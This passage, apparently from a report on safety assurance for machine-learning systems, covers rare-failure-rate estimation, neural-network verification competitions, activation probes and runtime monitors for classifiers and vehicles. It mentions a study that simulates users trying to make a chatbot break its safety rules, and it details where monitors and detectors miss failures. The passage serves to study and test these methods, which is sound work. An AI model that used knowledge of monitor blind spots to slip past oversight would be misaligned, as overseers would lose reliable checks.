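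Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a one in ten chance. Jones and colleagues fit a curve of this kind to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it.

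They forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 from test sets of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries was too low 72 per cent of the time. The better method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

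The forecasts also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues tested the method on increases of up to about a thousandfold. Using a curve fitted to ten points to extrapolate from 1,000 queries to a billion, a millionfold increase, would go far beyond that range.

Small probabilities add up over many queries, even when no single query is especially risky. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10 per cent.

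### Measuring a failure where it is common

Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further) to make some failure rarer. If this works, the failure can become too rare to count. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse the effect of the fine-tuning by degrees, which produces versions of the model in which the failure is common. They measure the failure rate in these versions and use the results to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model.

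The cases involve insecure computer code. In one, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has to write a program that compares two secret codes in the same amount of time whatever they contain. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. ALE first scans the modified versions of the model for a suitable one, without checking whether any output is a failure. It then draws 1,024 outputs from that version and labels each one. Here, 124 (12 per cent) were failures. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly they would become rarer as the modification is undone.

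Suppose the failure rate drops by an estimated factor of five with each step, and the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. The estimated failure rate is then 0.12 / 5^5.5, or about 1.7 in 100,000. If the rate actually drops sixfold per step, the true rate is almost three times lower. The method assumes that the drop per step stays constant all the way. Reichherzer and colleagues report this as an observation and do not prove that it must hold.

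Thirty-seven of 41 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates. The lowest rates were about one in 100,000, and counting failures that rare can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. For each case, the scans used a few thousand unlabelled outputs in addition to the labelled ones. The comparison includes only rates for which a direct count had found at least five failures, so it can't show how accurate ALE is for much rarer failures.

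Reichherzer and colleagues also used importance sampling on the same 1,024 outputs, weighting each failure by its probability in the model of interest. Some of their results for longer pieces of code show the effect of missed failure types. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the count.

| Failure rate by direct count | Share of those failures whose code also appeared in the modified model's sample | ALE estimate ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count |
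|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 of the direct count, so even the upper end was 50 times too low. In the second row, the estimate was 11 times too high and had a very wide interval, which one rare failure with a huge weight can cause. ALE's estimate was better in these two rows but far off in the third and fourth. An auditor couldn't tell which row applied, because calculating the second column requires the direct count that ALE is supposed to replace.

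ALE also requires the model's token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning, which are available to developers but often not to outside testers. The evidence so far comes from one model and short programming tasks.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. The researchers train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while trying to keep its outputs varied enough to cover the different ways the event can happen. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated reference rates, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million in the group that was easiest to check, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per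 estimate on the smaller model, 95 per cent of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true rate. That would be precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a system whose failure rate is close to the allowed limit.

### Guarantees that limit the wrong side

Most of the numbers above are estimates, which may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. A regulator needs an upper bound on the true failure rate. Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees, but neither provides a tight upper bound on that rate.

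*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, a close relative of multilevel splitting, with a score derived from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. Wang and colleagues applied it to a population of chatbot users in which a small, adjustable share tries to make the model break its safety rules. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6 per cent on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the result shows agreement only within that uncertainty. To calculate the reference rates, Wang and colleagues measured how often the model broke its rules in hostile conversations, which was 5 to 25 per cent of the time, and multiplied by the assumed share of hostile users. The reference rates were therefore low only because that assumed share was small.

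Their theorem assumes that no stage overestimates its survival rate on average. Under that assumption, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. An estimate of one in 100,000 therefore implies a true rate of at least one in 2 million, but it doesn't rule out a true rate of one in ten. The theorem protects a developer against a false alarm but doesn't give the public the protection it needs against false reassurance.

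*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the failure rate for a single prompt. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. The algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Any branches it misses could only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate, provided there is a reliable way to recognise harm. Three of the experiments counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so those bounds cover only the listed words.

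For upper bounds, Nazeri and colleagues resorted to sampling. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 to 100 answers, the upper bounds were between 4 and 28 per cent. In one case the true rate lay between 4 in 10 million and 5 in 100. Even this wide a range could be useful to a regulator with a limit of one in a billion, because the lower bound alone proves that the model exceeds the limit.

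An equally certain upper bound would require adding up the probabilities of harmless answers until less than one billionth of the total probability remained. Yang and colleagues calculate that even GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has about 10^47 possible ten-token answers. Assessors who need an upper bound without further assumptions still have to count failures, and bounding the failure rate at one in a billion takes 3 billion runs without a failure.

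### When nobody knows the input distribution

For a single fixed prompt, testers can read the probability of every answer from the model. Wu and Hilton also knew their input distributions exactly, because they had written them. Nobody has an exact distribution for what pedestrians will do next winter or what users will ask.

If conditions change in a known way, testers can reweight old results, as in the power-cut example. Suppose the sun is low in one in ten encounters on winter mornings, instead of one in 10,000. The testers in the glare example keep their 100 failures and change the weight from 0.0002 to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The estimate becomes one in 1,000, without any new runs. Wang and colleagues' method, however, needed new data when they switched to another style of attack. Its error was about 42 per cent until they recalibrated it with labelled examples from the new conditions, which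 reduced the error to 2.93 per cent.

If testers don't know the new distribution but can bound how far it differs from the old one, they can still bound the failure rate. If no input becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. In the power cut, encounters on dark streets became 500 times as common. A true failure rate of one in a million could therefore rise to one in 2,000 at most, as long as people on those streets behaved as they had in the tests.

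An attacker who finds one input that reliably makes the system fail can use it every time, so the failure rate on those attempts is close to 100 per cent, however rare the input was in testing.

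## What access to the model's internals adds

Random testing can miss such an input however long it runs. An assessor who has the network's parameters can sometimes use formal verification to prove that no such input exists. The assessor specifies a set of inputs and a forbidden output, and a program either proves that no input in the set produces that output or finds one that does, called a counterexample.

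### Working out the bounds by hand

Suppose a lane-keeping system measures x, the car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with positive values to the right and negative to the left. A network with two hidden units turns x into a warning score. Both units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), a common kind of neuron that turns negative numbers into zero.

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

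score = h₁ + h₂

The assessor wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5 while the car is within a metre of the centre. The input set is every x from −1 to 1, and the forbidden output is any score above 1.5.

The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Over this input set, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two lowest values and then the two highest puts the score between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, the method can't rule out a forbidden score.

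This is a false alarm. h₁ reaches 1 only when the car is a metre to the right, and h₂ is then 0. The method overlooked this because it bounded each unit separately. Splitting the input set at zero fixes the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is between 0 and 1, so the score is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the score is again between 0 and 1.

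The two cases cover the whole set, so the score never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

In a large network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer. Modern tools tighten them by bounding each unit with sloping lines, which preserve some of the connection between units, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. But each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases.

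Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a counterexample quickly confirms it, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables as networks with one hidden layer. A verifier that was always fast would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and four of the tools in the competition solved all 100 puzzles.

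### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the RoMA comparison. It advises an unmanned aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or indicates that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore built 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

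Earlier verification tools could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. The new program, Reluplex, could handle larger ones because it postponed splitting units into two cases. It let some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searched for a counterexample, repaired them one at a time, and split a unit only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

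For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For 41 networks, it also proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (a lower score means better advice). Those 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

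Two of the failed proofs were informative. In one network, Reluplex found an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, which failed in 35 networks, was stricter than it needed to be. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

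In the 2026 competition, tools had less than two minutes for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

### What the tools can prove now

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 cases in the main track, though its success depended heavily on the problem.

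| What the tool had to prove | Parameters in the network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft get sensible advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life behave sensibly | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Predicted power-grid settings nearly satisfy physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Slight pixel changes don't alter the label of a small photograph | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
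| Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label of a larger photograph | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Pixel changes don't alter the label of a traffic sign | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The most common property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input doesn't change the answer. Other properties limit the output over a range of inputs, or require it to change in the correct direction when the inputs change. For example, certain changes in the sensor readings should never raise the estimate of a part's remaining life.

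Levy and Perl put the practical limit of formal proof at a few thousand neurons. That limit no longer holds in general, since the network with 138 million parameters has more than 13 million neurons. Size matters less than how many neurons the allowed changes could switch on or off. If only a few pixels change slightly, most neurons stay as they are, and the tool doesn't have to check the on and off cases separately for them. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but at least 36 of the 45 claims about them were false, so no tool could have proved those.

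### Mistakes in the proof

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. One tool gave 94 such answers. The winner gave one, on problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

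The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 robustness cases on vision transformers, a type of image network, while the winner proved 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The people who designed the transformer problems had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose faulty tools. The organisers can't confirm ACT's 200 proofs, though they may be correct.

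Rounding causes subtler disagreements. Verification methods usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner claimed 34 proofs and two other tools each claimed 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the winner must have disagreed with each of the other two on at least one problem, yet none of the three was penalized. This is probably because the rules accept counterexamples that miss the required output by up to 0.0001 but don't count them as evidence against a proof.

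Reluplex had the same weakness, because its rounding checks did not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool itself.

### When the network steers something

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Proving that requires closed-loop reachability, which calculates every state the physical system could get into while the network controls it:

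1. Start with the set of possible states, such as the car's possible positions.
2. Bound the commands the network could give from those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound the states one step later.
4. Repeat from step 2 for as long as the proof has to cover, checking each time that the set contains no forbidden state.

The two hidden units from the lane-keeping example can also produce a steering command, 0.5h₂ − 0.5h₁, which always equals −0.5x. If each command moves the car sideways by that amount, its new position is x − 0.5x, or half the old one. A car that starts within a metre of the centre will then be within 50 centimetres of it after one step and 25 centimetres after two.

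Simple interval bounds give a different result. The command lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the position between −1 and 1, so their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After another step, the range is −2.25 to 2.25. If the car must stay within two metres of the centre, the method raises a false alarm after two steps, even though the car is getting closer to it.

The bounds grow because the method does not account for how a car on the right always gets a command to go left. Splitting the starting positions into smaller ranges helps, but each range still grows by half at every step, so a long journey requires a very large number of ranges. Tools such as CORA and NNV, which also competed in 2026, instead use geometric shapes that can represent how the command depends on the position.

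Another approach is to look for a set of safe states that the system can never leave, which avoids following the car step by step. In the example, a car within a metre of the centre is within 50 centimetres one step later, so it is still in the set. The same argument applies to every later step, so the assessor can conclude from a proof about a single step that the car stays within a metre of the centre forever.

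One group of problems in the 2026 competition used this approach on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 cases, and half of the proposed safe sets were faulty. Another group concerned the stability of a small quadrotor drone under a network controller. The two best tools settled all 80 cases, and no other tool proved any.

These proofs rely on a model of the physical system. In the drone problems, the model is a small network that approximates the drone's motion. The proof applies to this approximation, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind or a damaged rotor unless the model includes them. The lane-keeping example also assumes that the system receives the car's exact position. If the system has to estimate the position from camera images, the proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error, which brings back the problem of defining the images.

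### What the input set leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs the assessor specifies, and nobody can formally define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Most proofs about images therefore cover a set that is easy to define, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph in each pixel.

These sets can be tiny. In one group of competition problems, an indoor robot's camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but a pedestrian who takes one step changes the picture far more than such a shift does.

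It is harder to prove things about larger sets. Researchers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Largest change allowed in each pixel, as a share of the full range | Correct on the original photographs | Correct, with a proof that no allowed change alters the label |
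|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
| 8/255 | 57% | 35% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly. A manufacturer would have to accept many more everyday errors to get a guarantee against slight pixel changes, which would be a bad trade for a pedestrian detector.

Some researchers use a second network to define a more useful set of inputs. In one example from the competition, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier joins the generator to the network that estimates the distance. It then checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance for every picture the generator can draw from a small range of inputs. The best tools proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples to 12.

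This is closer to what a safety assessor needs, because it covers changes in the scene itself. However, the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, so it excludes a vehicle on its side if the generator never learned to produce one. A counterexample may also result from a flaw in the generator, such as showing the vehicle at the wrong distance.

Language raises the same difficulty. In another competition problem, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the result, for example by recognising when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. In 418 of 1,080 cases, the best tools proved that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, and they found counterexamples in all the others. But many points in a box may not correspond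 to any sentence, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, not pixels. It recommends that the network report a list of objects, with positions and uncertainties, and that engineers concentrate their proofs on the parts of the system that use this list. This makes the proofs more practical, but they depend on the assumption that the list is correct.

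### Probes

Assessors can also use a network's internals without proving anything. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal values, called activations. To train one, researchers record the activations on many inputs and label each input for the feature they want to detect. A probe might detect from the activations that a street is dark, even though the network outputs only "no pedestrian".

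This could help with the hidden triggers behind Srivastava's limits on black-box testing. Srivastava measures a probe's quality, g, by adding the share of trigger inputs it flags to the share of other inputs it correctly ignores, and subtracting 1. A probe that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. To estimate the average harm in use to within r, with a probability of at most h of a larger error, the theorem calls for

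(18 / (g²r²)) × ln(12/h)

samples from actual use and the same number from testing. If the probe is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, g is 0.5. With r = 0.01 and h = 0.05, the formula gives

18 / (0.25 × 0.0001) × ln(240) ≈ 3.9 million

This many samples are enough under the theorem, but they may not be necessary. If testers can measure the harm in each sample from actual use, they can average it directly without the probe, and only about 18,000 samples are then enough by Hoeffding's inequality. The probe is useful when testers can collect inputs from actual use but can't tell which outputs did harm. They then use the probe to estimate how common the trigger is in use, and the test data to estimate how much harm the trigger causes.

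The proof also contains a mistake. Suppose one input in ten contains the trigger, both in testing and in use. If these inputs always cause the maximum harm of 1 and the others cause none, the average harm is 0.1. But with the 75 per cent probe, Srivastava's method gives an estimate that approaches about −0.03 as testers collect more samples. The figure of 4 million is therefore a rough indication at best. A corrected method would need more samples if the trigger were rare in testing, because testers would have few examples from which to learn how much harm it causes.

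Even a corrected method would need samples from actual use. For a new kind of emergency, none exist until it begins, and collecting them then may take too long. The fleet of 1,000 cars in the power-cut example, each meeting one pedestrian a minute, would need about 66 hours to encounter 3.9 million pedestrians, and the power would probably be back by then. Testers could substitute other data, but Srivastava calculates that this adds an error that grows with the difference between the substitute and real use. If the two differ by 5 per cent, the error could be as large as 0.05, five times the tolerance in the example. The probe may also be less accurate in the emergency, since its quality was measured in ordinary conditions.

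A model's activations can sometimes predict its failures better than its outputs do. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on language models' activations to detect wrong answers. The probes did better than methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, provided that they were applied to the activations at the words containing the answer. But probes trained on one kind of question often transferred poorly to others, which is a serious weakness for predicting failures in new conditions.

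In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the activations of robot-control models during successful and failed attempts at tasks, then tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. It predicted failures better than the alternatives they tried, including methods based on uncertainty in the model's outputs. The new tasks also involved handling objects in broadly similar ways, so the results don't show that the detector would work in a flood or a power cut.

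Probes are also fast, because the network has already computed the activations they read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) found that probes recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. In roles that allow less than a second for a decision, this speed may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

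### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that it is a mistake to build a black box and then try to explain it, and that nobody should use one for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. Unless an explanation amounts to the model itself, it will fail to match the model on some inputs. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell when.

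Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She argues that if many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

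Her argument is strongest when each input, such as a temperature or a number of past offences, already has a meaning. Many time-critical systems have inputs like these. If a reactor's protection system used a short list of rules about pressure and temperature, engineers could look for a missing case before it caused an accident. They could also prove properties of such a list much more easily than those of a network.

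The argument is weaker for images and language. One pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels can't describe a pedestrian. Rudin and her collaborators tried to solve this in *This Looks Like That* (2019) with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture, such as the head or wing, with parts of training pictures. It was about as accurate as similar ordinary networks. But Hoffmann and colleagues argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that the network measures similarity by its internal values, which may not match what people see. They showed that slight noise or image compression could change which parts the network treated as similar. For open-ended language, no readable model performs nearly as well as large language models.

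Engineers can still combine the two kinds of model, much as Zheng and colleagues suggest. A network detects the objects on the road, and readable rules determine how the car should respond. An assessor can check a rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is within stopping distance", but the rule will not make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed.

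## Detecting during operation that the model is about to fail

A runtime monitor is meant to detect, while the car is driving, that the network has missed a pedestrian, and to raise an alarm in time for a fallback controller or the driver to respond. At 45 mph, with the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the monitor can use only part of the 0.7-second budget, because the response takes up the rest. Some monitors read the network's activations, as probes do, but many need only its inputs and outputs, so engineers can attach them to a black-box model.

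### The model's own confidence

The monitor that needs the least computation uses the confidence that a classifier already reports. The classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest share falls below a threshold. This check takes almost no extra time, but it misses mistakes when the classifier gives the wrong answer a high share.

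ReLU networks are prone to such mistakes because their scores tend to keep growing linearly far from the training data. Suppose the score for "lamp post" is x and the score for "pedestrian" is 2x. At x = 1, the network's confidence in "pedestrian" is 73 per cent. At x = 10, which may be far outside the training data, its confidence is 99.995 per cent.

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) describes a network that was 94 per cent confident when it mislabelled a picture of clothing, and less confident when it labelled another picture correctly. Calibration rescales the confidence values so that, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so there is still no threshold that rejects the wrong answer and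 accepts the right one.

### Disagreement and distance

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and raise an alarm when their answers differ. Five networks need about five times the computation of one, although they can run in parallel. Like other redundant parts, the networks may fail together, and the monitor misses the mistake if they all give the same wrong answer. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that such ensembles generally performed best when conditions changed, but the uncertainty estimates of every method tested got worse as the change grew.

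A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. The trust score, which Lahoti and colleagues use as a baseline, divides the distance to the nearest group of training examples from any other class by the distance to the nearest group from the predicted class. If a picture labelled "lamp post" is 6 units from the nearest pedestrians and 2 from the nearest lamp posts, it scores 3. If the distances are swapped, it scores a third, and the label is suspect. How long this takes depends on how quickly the monitor can search the stored examples. The main weakness is the definition of distance, especially for data with many dimensions. Two pictures of the same person can differ in most of their pixels, while pictures of a road with and without a distant pedestrian may differ in only a few.

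Lahoti and colleagues train a separate model to predict from an input whether the classifier will make an error. Its training examples are labeled by whether the classifier got them right. The model is an ensemble of decision trees, and disagreement among the trees indicates that an input is unlike the training data. The researchers report better results than with the trust score. But such a model has little to learn from if the classifier makes hardly any errors on its training data.

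### Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognise

Recognising unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn to do this in general. By "learn" they mean that enough familiar examples bring the detector's error close to the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve, whatever unfamiliar inputs come up later.

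Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. A blurred shape at night, for example, could be a pedestrian or an animal that never appeared in the training data. The best response depends on how often such shapes turn out to be the animal, and familiar examples contain no information about that frequency.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable under narrower conditions. One result requires that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, that only finitely many inputs are possible, and that the detector is flexible enough. Another requires that there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs and that, for each one, a single detector performs almost as well as possible against every kind of unfamiliar input that might come with it. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but so large that learning could take more examples than anyone can collect.

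Experiments show that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of detection methods and found none that was best in every test. On a network trained on ImageNet, one of the stronger methods gave an unfamiliar picture a higher alarm score than a familiar one about 96 per cent of the time when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, but only about 78 per cent of the time when they showed new categories similar to the known ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this weakness is fundamental to methods that rely on a classifier's features or confidence, because a network trained only to tell its known categories apart may represent a new object in the same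 way as a familiar one.

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a failure. A self-driving car that misclassifies a horse-drawn carriage as a truck may still keep a safe distance from it.

### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

*SafeML* (2020) compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. For each measurement, such as a picture's brightness, it calculates the share of values below each level in both sets. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two shares at any level. If 5 per cent of training pictures and 60 per cent of recent ones are darker than a certain level, the distance is at least 0.55. When the distance is large, the system stops relying on the classifier and uses another method or alerts a person.

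The calculation is quick, but the monitor first has to collect enough inputs. A batch of 100 pictures takes ten seconds to collect at ten pictures a second, which is far more time than the braking system has. One odd picture among the 100 changes each share by at most one percentage point, so the method could detect that a car has driven into fog but would probably miss one unusual pedestrian.

SafeML also uses the distance to estimate the classifier's accuracy. In one test, each of two classes occupied a pair of opposite corners of a square, so no straight line could separate them. A classifier that could draw only straight lines averaged 59 per cent accuracy, with 51 per cent in its worst trial, but five versions of the distance measure estimated its accuracy at between 76 and 99 per cent. The estimates were much closer for classifiers that suited the data. A model can get new inputs wrong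 even when they look just like its training data.

### Rejecting doubtful answers

Each of these signals misses something, so a monitor can combine them. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, which computes up to nine measures of uncertainty. These measures include the classifier's confidence, its agreement with other classifiers, and whether it gives the same label to the most similar training examples. Another measure uses a network that compresses and reconstructs each input, and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly. A final step turns the measures into a decision to accept or reject the classifier's answer.

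SPROUT can reject a wrong answer but doesn't correct it. Suppose a classifier gets 95 answers out of 100 right, and the monitor rejects four of the five wrong answers and two of the right ones. The system then receives 93 right answers, one wrong answer and six rejections. The monitor has removed 80 per cent of the errors, and two thirds of its rejections were justified.

Khokhar and colleagues tested SPROUT on 35 data sets with more than 20 classifiers. They report that it rejected a significant portion of the errors, and in some cases all of them. That is encouraging, but a test set with few errors can't show that a monitor will catch nearly all errors in service. The time SPROUT adds depends on which measures it uses. Reading the classifier's confidence takes almost no time, while checking the neighbours requires searching the training data and running the classifier several more times.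 If a detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there may be no answer for SPROUT to reject.

### False alarms

A monitor that checks ten decisions a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of them, that is 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A car that braked hard at each alarm would be dangerous, and a driver who was warned that often would soon ignore the warnings.

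A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose the monitor's scores for ordinary decisions and for failures follow bell curves with the same spread, but the average score for failures is three standard deviations higher.

| False-alarm rate per decision | False alarms per hour | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 4% |
| 1% | 360 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 54% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 76% |
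| 0.001% | 0.36 | 90% |

For the monitor to raise only one false alarm an hour and miss only one failure in 100, the averages would have to be more than six standard deviations apart.

This is made worse because failures are rare. If one decision in a million is a dangerous failure, one occurs about every 28 hours. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms in that time and still has a 54 per cent chance of missing the failure.

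Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for three suspicious decisions in a row. This would cut the 36 false alarms an hour to about one in 28,000 hours if errors in successive pictures were independent, but they are not, so the improvement is much smaller. Waiting also uses 0.2 seconds of the time budget.

### Forecasting a violation a few seconds ahead

Many false alarms concern errors that would have done no harm. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand's *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) therefore describes a monitor that tries to predict whether the vehicle will break a safety limit. The monitor receives the conditions of the journey, such as the weather, the network's recent outputs, and the vehicle's recent distance from the limit. It forecasts a range of possible distances for each of the next three seconds, and raises an alarm if the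 chosen forecast reaches the limit at any point.

The researchers tested four forecasting models in simulators. In the aviation case, a network had to keep a taxiing aircraft within 5 metres of a runway's centreline and 5 degrees of its direction, in 1,996 simulated runs of about 200 seconds each. In the driving case, a network had to keep a car within 5 metres of the centre of the track, in 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. The three-second horizon was the shortest time they thought a person would need to take over at 30 mph.

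The table gives average results for the best model, a Temporal Fusion Transformer. The median forecast is the middle of the predicted range. The cautious forecast is a value that the vehicle has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying below, according to the model.

| Safety limit | Forecast used | Violations missed | False alarms | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
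| Aircraft's distance from line | Median | 729 | 348 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft's distance from line | Cautious | 17 | 4,026 | Nearly 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft's direction | Median | 867 | 345 | 62% | 80% |
| Aircraft's direction | Cautious | 154 | 4,809 | 93% | 31% |
| Car's distance from centre | Median | 56 | 13 | 63% | 88% |
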